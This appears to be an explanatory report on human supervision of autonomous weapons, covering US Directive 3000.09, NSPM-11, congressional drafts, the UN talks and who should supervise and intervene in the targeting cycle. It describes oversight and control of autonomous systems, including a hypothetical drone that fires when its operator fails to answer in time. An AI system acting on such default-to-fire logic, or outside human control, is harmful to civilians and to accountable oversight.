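# Human supervision of autonomous weapons: who must supervise, and how often

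## What it means to supervise an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An engagement is one attack by the weapon on one target or target group. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles, rockets and aircraft. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) found automatic air defense systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries.

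The people responsible for an autonomous weapon supervise it instead of firing it, which means they watch it operate and have the information, time, authority and technical means to change or stop what it is doing. Governments, commanders and lawyers still disagree about who should supervise and how often that person must check or approve the weapon's actions. The answers affect whom a court can hold responsible after a wrongful attack.

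### A ship's gun in automatic mode

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun that warships carry as a last defense against anti-ship missiles. A sailor can operate it from a panel in the combat information center, the room where the crew directs combat. The US Navy training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar* describes two main modes. In manual mode, the system identifies a threat and displays a recommendation to fire, and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer program identifies the threat, fires at it and checks whether it has been destroyed.

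When the gun is in automatic mode and its radar detects a fast object, the computer calculates whether the object is approaching, whether its path will hit the ship and how fast it is moving. The gun fires if the object is on course to hit and its speed is within a preset range. Against missiles it fires 4,500 rounds a minute, according to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a rate that would empty the 1,550-round magazine in about twenty seconds. The sailor at the panel does not approve any of these steps, but can use a manual override to make the gun disengage. There may be very little time to do so, because the Navy wanted responses faster than human reactions, as Kunstmann explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025).

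In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told the UK Parliament that a Phalanx gun in automatic mode can engage missiles without immediate human supervision. SIPRI reports that armed forces intend all air defense systems to operate under human supervision, with a commander who activates the system and can stop it at any time. These accounts can both be right, because Watts describes what the gun is able to do and SIPRI describes how a crew is supposed to use it.

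### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023) classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. Its definitions are now used well beyond the US military.

- An **autonomous weapon system** can select and engage targets after activation with no further action by an operator, the person who runs or watches the weapon while it is in use.
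- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The operator need not approve each engagement.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the munition.

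By these definitions the Phalanx is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode and a semi-autonomous weapon in manual mode.

Many writers use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A human in the loop must approve each engagement, while a human on the loop can stop a weapon that otherwise proceeds on its own. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first term to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones. One reason the match is inexact is that an operator can select a "specific target group", so that one choice covers several attacks. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not.

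In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the US definition does not settle whether an operator has selected those targets.

### Control, approval and limits

PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) describes the deployment of an autonomous weapon as opening a period in which the weapon can apply force without direct human approval. Supervision is human oversight of the weapon during that period. It is easy to confuse with other ways of governing a weapon, such as direct control, in which a person decides to attack a specific target, and where and when to do so.

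Approval and supervision differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a sailor operating a Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, freezes, the gun won't fire in manual mode but can still fire in automatic mode.

Commentators disagree about whether supervision without approval is enough. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 for the standard that people must keep substantial control over attacks, and asked for a positive human act to start each one. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts that supervision alone falls short of this standard by definition, but argues that requiring a positive act for every engagement would remove the advantage that makes armed forces want autonomous weapons. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubts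 that approval would solve the problem. If software has picked a target from millions of data points in a split second, the soldier who must approve it has little to check it against. Boutin's doubt seems well founded, because requiring someone to press a button means that attacks no longer go ahead by default, but it gives that person no extra knowledge.

People can also limit a weapon before they launch or activate it, as with the Phalanx's preset speed range. Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, lists several more limits in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, drawing on an April 2026 summary by the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons. The chair asked states to keep a responsible chain of command, anticipate and control the weapon's effects, prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, confine it to a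 defined perimeter, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time. Much of that work happens before anyone switches the weapon on, but timely deactivation most clearly needs a person watching.

Winter objects that the list does not cover how far an operator should be able to intervene in an attack. Proposals range from a power to cancel, suspend or modify attacks to direct control "at all times", and Winter prefers the strict end of that range. Taken literally, though, constant direct control would mean the weapon was no longer operating autonomously.

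### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs information, time, authority and a working means to intervene. Without any one of them, the person is present but cannot supervise.

A supervisor first needs information. If the panel shows that the gun is tracking something but not what it is, the sailor has no grounds for stopping it or for letting it continue. The US Department of Defense therefore requires displays that give clear feedback on the system's status and clearly show which actions are the operator's and which the system will perform. How the information is presented also matters. Trabucco suggests that an operator may react differently to a 95 percent probability that a target is hostile than to a one-in-twenty chance that it is not, although the two are equivalent.

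Trabucco also describes a hypothetical case in which the operator runs out of time. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests authorization to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. This operator received an alert and could have refused the request, but did not have enough time to decide, and the drone was designed to treat a lack of response as authorization.

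Inspecting the equipment does not show whether an operator has the authority to intervene. A sailor may have a good display and a working override but be under orders to ask an officer before using the override. The officer is then the supervisor, if anyone is, and can supervise only with the same information as the sailor and a fast way to reply. A commander, the person with authority to order or authorize the weapon's use and to set its limits, must tell the operator beforehand which interventions need no permission.

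The last requirement is that the operator's commands can physically reach the weapon in time. A radio override is useless once an enemy jams the link, however alert and well informed the operator is, and so is a stop command that arrives after the weapon has fired. SIPRI reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times, and that controversy over autonomous targeting helped end several American and European projects for weapons that would search for targets by themselves.

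### Why the use of a weapon matters as well as its design

The Altius 600 and 700 are drones from the US company Anduril. According to Just Security, the Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. Used that way, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon, even if its software could do more under other orders. The evidence for this practice is the company's own statement, which an outsider could not confirm by examining the drone.

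The US Department of Defense requires commanders to use each weapon system in keeping with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous, so they cannot freely change how it is supervised.

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. It has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s. After launch, it flies to an area its users fixed in advance, searches for radar signals and, without further approval, attacks a transmitter it finds. The users choose only a class of target and a place. That choice is too broad to count as a specific target group, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

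A later version, the Harop, can work fully autonomously or with an operator. Azerbaijan's forces reportedly used it with an operator to hit six Armenian targets in April 2016. SIPRI calls this the human-in-the-loop mode, but generally describes the mode as one in which an operator supervises the weapon and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. That description would also fit a human on the loop. It is safer to ask what the weapon does if the operator does nothing than to rely on the label.

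The Bullfrog, a robotic mount that detects and tracks drones and aims a machine gun at them, is a current example of the same looseness. The US Marine Corps chose it in July 2026 for a vehicle-borne air defense system, and the Army and Navy already use it. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*, calls it an autonomous weapon system. But TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reports that, according to the manufacturer, an operator must give the command to fire, which would make it semi-autonomous in that use. TechSpot doubts that the command means much when software has found, identified and tracked the target. Company footage also shows the gun switching from aerial objects to targets on the ground, with no visible software protection against identifying people as targets. Firing at a person on a street may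 require a much more thorough check than firing at a drone in an empty sky.

### Where people can act in the targeting cycle

Armed forces organize attacks as a targeting cycle, which runs from planning to damage assessment. Versions differ in the number and names of the steps. The version below follows an autonomous weapon through an attack.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
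| Planning | Staff choose an objective, an area and a weapon | Reject an autonomous weapon for this place or purpose |
| Authorization | A commander permits use against stated targets, in a stated area, for a stated time | Refuse, narrow the area or shorten the time |
| Activation | An operator enters the limits and launches the weapon or switches it on | Check the settings against the authorization; choose a mode that requires approval |
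| Detection and identification | Sensors find objects, and software compares them with preset criteria | Compare the result with other information, such as civilian flight paths |
| Selection | Software ranks the targets and picks one | Choose the target, or remove it from the list |
| Engagement | The weapon attacks | Approve or abort, if time and the link allow |
| Damage assessment | Sensors or people judge the result | Forbid another attack, change the limits or deactivate the weapon |

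After launching a Harpy, operators cannot intervene until someone assesses the damage. The Phalanx in automatic mode carries out every step from detection to damage assessment, so a sailor who wants to prevent a second burst must act before the system finishes assessing the damage from the first.

The early steps therefore matter a great deal. Trabucco argues that operational planning gets too little attention, given how much the danger to civilians depends on whether the weapon is used in a city or in an empty stretch of sea or desert. Boutin points out that commanders can examine a system's reliability before they deploy it and arrange continued monitoring, whereas the operator who fires it may have little real control.

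International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies throughout the cycle. The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers must also take precautions to spare civilians, such as verifying targets and calling off an attack that proves unlawful. The Phalanx calculates path and speed but does not weigh civilian harm against military advantage. People have to do that, and because the weapon is so fast, they have to do most of it before they select automatic mode.

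### Software that only recommends targets

Some military software finds or ranks targets and leaves the attack to people. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, connects operators with sensors and data to support their decisions. It is not itself a weapon, and the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Unlike with an autonomous weapon, no attack follows if nobody acts on the software's recommendation.

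Whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on the mode its crew chooses. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System combines data from a ship's sensors and assigns weapons to threats. According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a crew can have it recommend when to engage or set it to an automatic mode in which it fires the weapons.

People who check a machine's recommendations face some of the same difficulties as people who supervise weapons, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The amount of this work may grow because the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster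 than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Companies are also developing AI agents that would plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and it is unclear where these would fall among the US categories, according to Just Security.

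## Finding out which rules the supervision must meet

No treaty and no US policy in force fixes how often a person must look at an autonomous weapon or approve what it does. The existing rules are not equally binding. The law of armed conflict binds every party to a war, and a defense ministry's policy binds its own forces. Principles agreed at the United Nations carry only political weight, and a bill binds nobody until it becomes law. Anyone setting up supervision should start with the law, then move to less binding rules, because a less binding rule can add to a more binding one but cannot excuse a breach of it.

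### The law of armed conflict

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the most detailed treaty rules on attacks. It places the duties to verify targets and avoid excessive civilian harm on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". For an autonomous weapon, this includes at least the commander who authorizes its use, and often the operator who chooses its settings.

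Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This is the closest the law comes to a duty to supervise, but the article does not specify who must carry it out or whether anyone has to keep watching for mistakes.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes this law, describes the customary version of the rule as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. A force that buys a weapon with no stop control would have a weak argument that stopping it was never feasible, because planners must also take feasible precautions when they choose the weapon, and they could have chosen another.

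Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons before using them. A reviewer can attach conditions, such as requiring the crew to keep a working override in a particular mode or area. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy also requires legal reviews.

### The US directive in 2012 and 2023

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It binds the department's personnel, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. It does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

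| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons "shall" allow appropriate levels of it | Weapons "will" allow appropriate levels of it |
| Duties of people | Those who authorize, direct or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement | The same, plus the department's ethical principles for AI |
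| Limits on an engagement | The weapon finishes within the intended time, or it stops or asks the operator | Adds the intended area and other constraints |
| Senior review | Three senior officials, before development and before fielding | The same two stages, with explicit rules for modified weapons |
| Defensive exception | Supervised weapons that protect crewed sites and platforms and do not select humans as targets | Equipment targets only; adds networked defense and the protection of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
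| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No such rule |

Both versions require weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also noted the change from "shall" to "will", saying that "shall" indicates a legal obligation while "will" merely suggests that something is going to happen. A Pentagon official replied that the change followed the department's style guide and was not intentional. The drafters did keep "must" for the senior approvals, so a lawyer could argue that the difference matters.

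The US government explained the standard in an August 2018 paper for the UN expert group on these weapons. It argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that exercising judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

The US Department of Defense's directive assigns duties to people who authorize or direct a weapon's use or operate it, but doesn't name any of them as the supervisor. The military services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also make sure that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions. The directive does not specify a minimum rank or how many weapons one operator may watch.

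The directive's rule on time and area limits comes closest to setting how often an operator must supervise a weapon. Suppose a commander authorizes a weapon for thirty minutes over a strip of coast. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within that time and area, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The commander therefore decides in advance when the weapon must stop or get more input, and the directive sets no maximum time or area. The 2012 version required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way. Since 2023 those measures need only provide "sufficient confidence", which is a more realistic standard given what testing can show, but also a lower one.

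Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they check that the design allows for human judgment in the weapon's expected use. Before fielding, they check that displays, doctrine and training have been shown to work, and that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's data, surroundings and use. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets change substantially. A team that judges supervision after an incident should therefore compare the weapon's actual use with its approved use.

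The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause excluded the legal review. The 2023 clause dropped that exclusion, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews. LawAI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the defense act for fiscal year 2026.

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. That description is fair for the changes to the review process but less so for those in the last two rows of the table.

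**The defensive exception.** Weapons such as the Phalanx gun do not need senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend against attacks that leave little time to respond (time-critical attacks) or come in overwhelming numbers (saturation attacks). In 2012 this exception covered the defense of installations and platforms with people on them. The 2023 version allows the weapon to be located outside the installation it protects. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. An autonomous gun can now protect an uncrewed boat without senior review, as long as an operator can step in and the gun fires only at equipment.

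The exception removes only the senior review, so the rules on human judgment, testing, training and the law of war still apply. A crew that set a defensive gun to pick out people approaching a base would be outside the exception, and their commander would need specific approval first. Neither version bans autonomous weapons that target people.

**Lost communications.** Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone had to be designed so that it would not pick new targets by itself if the radio link failed. The 2023 version dropped this rule. The practical effect is limited because a weapon that broke the 2012 rule could still be submitted to senior officials for approval. Under the 2023 version, a drone meant to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and so needs senior review, unless a defensive exception covers it. But operators no longer have a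 written default for a broken link, so their own orders need to supply one.

### "A human has always been in the loop"

In June 2026 a Defense Department official described the policy more simply. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The 2023 directive does not use the phrase "in the loop". The phrase usually means that a person must approve each engagement, and in that sense the official's statement is wrong. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which need no such approval, and sets out how officials may permit them. An operator-supervised weapon is one kind of autonomous weapon, so senior officials could also permit a weapon that nobody can override.

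The statement is easier to defend if "in the loop" means only that a person decided to use the weapon and is responsible for it. The same official said responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. A commander who took "in the loop" literally might assume somebody was approving each shot when nobody was.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 5, 2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". It must also fit the memorandum's general policy of speeding up the use of AI in national security.

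The memorandum defines the chain of command as a properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to a definition of supervision, but the phrase "human judgment" does not appear. The passage that holds commanders accountable concerns Americans' civil liberties and does not mention the people a weapon might strike.

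Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later to warn about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what would offset those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

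The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. There is no known published replacement, and the Pentagon's directives website carries the January 2023 text, so that is the version to use until a replacement appears. The president also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the rules may not be public. Anyone in the department who is planning supervision should ask about unpublished guidance before settling the plan.

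### When a supplier's terms are stricter than the policy

A contract can also restrict how a force uses a weapon's software. The US company Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the Pentagon on terms that barred its use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, but he accepted partially autonomous ones. The Pentagon replied that it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore more about who sets the limits than about an actual weapon. Anthropic sued after the administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude and the Pentagon labeled the company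 a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's terms were stricter than the directive, which lets senior officials approve a fully autonomous weapon. The terms still allowed software that helps people find targets. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran, according to NOTUS.

The June memorandum makes such terms hard to keep in US contracts. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring read this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

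The government can reasonably argue that a supplier able to switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle would be an unaccountable supervisor outside the chain of command. But the government could ban remote shutdown without banning agreed limits on use. Without such limits, the duty to refuse an unsuitable use falls entirely on the military's own reviewers and commanders.

### British and NATO policy

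The United Kingdom asks for "appropriate human oversight" in Joint Service Publication 936, its 2024 rulebook for military AI. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares this with an earlier British policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which describes "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under that paper, people can exercise control either by supervising the system in real time or by setting limits on it beforehand. On that reading, a British commander could meet the standard without anyone watching the weapon, if the limits were tight enough.

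NATO's principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. A multinational force might have to satisfy all of these wordings at once. It would do better to write down how supervision will work, including who can override the weapon and when authorization expires, than to look for a phrase every member accepts.

### What Congress has proposed

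The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the US standard more concrete in its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on June 10, 2026. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to:

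- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene in or terminate their operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give the people in control adequate monitoring data
- keep records of target selection data and logic
- comply with international law, rules of engagement and department policy

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop the process by issuing a new version of the directive. An incident repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft would bar AI systems from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. At the same time, the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

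This checklist is better than the directive's general standard because an inspector can test for most of the items, but it still doesn't specify who should supervise or how often. NOTUS noted that the bill doesn't describe what human judgment would look like. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) concluded in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps in civilian protection remained.

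In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a House subcommittee instead proposed that the Pentagon update its own policies to include requirements for human involvement, oversight and testing. These would also apply to software that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. The directive does not currently cover much of that software because it is not a weapon. The subcommittee also proposed a program to report and track AI incidents.

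A recent audit suggests why Congress might want firmer rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials from four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets, which encourage such monitoring.

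The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo that is not a binding instruction. But the Pentagon office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten positions. The Senate's plan faces a similar problem because it relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose funding would fall by two-thirds under this year's Pentagon budget request, according to the Arms Control Association.

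In October, the Center for American Progress still urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Negotiators often drop or reword committee provisions, so the Senate's human-judgment and incident-reporting clauses can be relied on only if they appear in that final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). If they do, they will bind the Pentagon only once the bill becomes law.

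### The United Nations talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement, which helps explain why the wording has changed slowly.

In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Another is that states should operate the weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". Under a third, human-machine interaction can take any form and can take place at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles do not mention deactivation.

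In its 2023 report, the expert group agreed that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law", but did not specify that the control must be human. The group also agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. In later drafts, the chair called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term.

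By April 2026 the chair's summary, as Winter describes it, combined a responsible chain of command with a defined perimeter and timely deactivation. Deactivation is the most important addition for supervisors. An accountable commander with no means of stopping the weapon could meet the 2019 principles, but timely deactivation requires a working control and somebody ready to use it.

The expert group adopted its report, which contains elements for a future agreement, on September 4, 2026. On November 21 governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The UN wording creates no new duties for now, but it is a reasonable guide to what future rules may contain.

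### Whether the rules should be binding

Since 2021, the Red Cross has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under the treaty, other autonomous weapons would be restricted by target type, duration, area and scale, and could not be used where civilians are present. The Red Cross also wants "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

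The Red Cross mainly argues that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack, and so may be unable to make the judgments that the law requires. It also objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software. Campaigners, including Human Rights Watch, add that existing law is too general for states to apply consistently. Most governments favor new rules. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution to continue work on the subject, with three against, although supporting more talks does not mean that a state supports a particular treaty.

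The United States and Russia oppose binding rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. American officials add that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate, and that a premature ban might prevent this. The Science Diplomat reports that the United States instead proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. The accuracy argument has some force for a gun that shoots down missiles, but it is a better argument for rules that distinguish between uses than for having no new rules. Existing law also does not settle the matter, because it does not make clear whether anyone must keep watching after launch.

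Participants in this debate repeatedly disagree over whether the standard should be "meaningful human control" or the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment." "Judgment" concerns the quality of a person's decision, which may come hours before an attack. "Control" suggests continuing power over the weapon and, for the campaigners who introduced the term, a human decision on each attack. A commander can exercise judgment but have little control afterward, for example by studying an empty stretch of sea and then launching a radar-hunting drone over it that can't be called back. An operator who approves each target in two seconds has formal control but little time for judgment.

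Neither phrase is precise enough to instruct a crew, but the detailed proposals are easier to compare. The Red Cross wants limits on time and area, and the 2023 directive already requires weapons to stay within the limits that commanders intend. The Red Cross would also require a means of deactivation, whereas the directive's AI principles require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. They differ most over whether an autonomous weapon may select people as targets. The Red Cross would forbid this, while a US commander could use such a weapon with senior approval and within the law of war.

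## Deciding who supervises

Several people influence what an autonomous weapon attacks, and they differ in what they know and what they can change. The phrases "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" don't specify who should supervise a given weapon.

| Person | What this person can see | What this person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The weapon's display, alerts and faults, and sometimes live video | Settings within the authorization; can stop the weapon if the controls and link work |
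| Commander who authorizes the attack | The mission, the intelligence, the rules of engagement and the position of friendly forces | Whether to use the weapon, and against which targets, where and for how long |
| Targeting staff and legal adviser | Evidence about targets, estimates of civilian harm and legal limits | The target list, the choice of weapon and the advice the commander gets |
| Officials who approve fielding | Test results, the legal review and the planned uses | Whether units get the weapon, in which modes and on what conditions |
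| Engineers | How the software recognizes targets and where it fails | Target profiles, displays, stop controls and default behavior |

Usually only the operator and the commander can act while the weapon is running. The others cannot fully supervise it because they cannot end an attack, but they still decide much of what a supervisor can see and do.

Officials who approve fielding can have considerable power before a system is fielded, but that power does not help a unit whose drones are already in the air. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created an office to manage most US military drone programs. The office can halt the fielding of any system that is not ready for production, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*.

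### Whom the law addresses

Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I places the duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, so the duties depend on what a person does, not on rank. On an ordinary reading, a junior operator who picks the search area for a loitering munition is deciding upon an attack, but an operator who only watches a screen may not be.

Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent breaches of the protocol and the Geneva Conventions by people under their command or control, suppress breaches where necessary, and report them. Commanders must also make sure their subordinates know their legal duties.

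Article 87 makes commanders responsible for supervising the operators who supervise an autonomous weapon. A commander who learns that operators routinely leave a gun in automatic mode under a civilian flight path must step in before they cause an unlawful attack. The article does not make the weapon itself a subordinate, because a commander cannot instruct or discipline software.

Neither article settles whether one person must perform all these duties. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, found that governments and experts do not even agree on whether a machine may make some of the judgments the law requires. Some hold that only people may make them. Others care mainly about the result and would accept machine judgments that reduced unlawful harm. Under a middle position, people remain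 responsible but may, and perhaps must, rely on machines where this makes unlawful harm less likely.

The disagreement affects what a supervisor needs to know. If only people may weigh civilian harm against military advantage, someone must have enough information to do so for each attack, or for a set of attacks small enough to judge together. If results are what count, the supervisor mostly needs to know how often the weapon makes mistakes in conditions like the present ones. The UN principle that people must retain responsibility rules out blaming the weapon, but as Boulanin and colleagues point out, it does not settle how far people may rely on the weapon in carrying out their duties.

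### The operator nearest the weapon

An operator often has the most recent view of the target area and the only control that works within seconds. Putting the operator in charge also gives investigators an obvious person to question.

But someone close to the weapon does not necessarily know the target. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, showed this in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Her example is a crewed aircraft, an F-16 whose pilot has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before the flight, the pilot gets a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons, the weather forecast and an estimate of civilian harm, which is low as long as the crew takes certain precautions.

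The pilot flies within range of the compound, a computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot usually does not see the compound or do any intelligence work or legal analysis during the flight. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander did that work earlier. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the pilot may get even less information, and sometimes does not know what kind of target it is.

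The example is hypothetical, but Ekelhof based the research behind it on conversations with more than 50 practitioners and on observation of military exercises. The example weakens the assumption that whoever releases a weapon is the right person to judge whether the attack is lawful. The operator of an autonomous weapon can fairly be held responsible for missing a fault warning or a bus on the screen, but usually not for whether a building on the target list is really a barracks.

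### Control spread across the targeting process

Ekelhof concludes that the debate focuses too narrowly on the operator and the moment the weapon is released. Staff set objectives, approve targets and estimate civilian harm, sometimes before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Because many people already share control, Ekelhof would ask how the military organization as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions.

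Critics of shared responsibility fear that it could leave many people partly to blame and nobody fully to blame. Its defenders reply that layered decisions are already normal in military operations. According to Boulanin and colleagues, defenders consider sharing acceptable if the chain of command makes clear who decides what, over whom and when, and if people can foresee the weapon's effects, manage it throughout its use and trace who made which decision. This is a good answer, but only for a force that meets those conditions, which takes more than involving many people.

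In the F-16 example, staff approved one particular compound, which does not move, so their approval is probably still sound when the pilot releases the bombs. In many autonomous attacks, staff send a weapon to look for radars or vehicles. They approve only a type of target in an area and do not check the individual object that the weapon eventually selects. When control is spread across the planning process, nobody makes that last check unless the force assigns it to someone.

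### Command as the place of control

Some governments and experts want one person, normally a commander, to be responsible for using the weapon. In the version Boulanin and colleagues describe, whoever authorizes activation and manages the weapon's operation must make the legal judgments, even if operators carry out some of them and higher headquarters or software contributes. The main argument for this approach is that a commander is best placed to judge an attack in its context.

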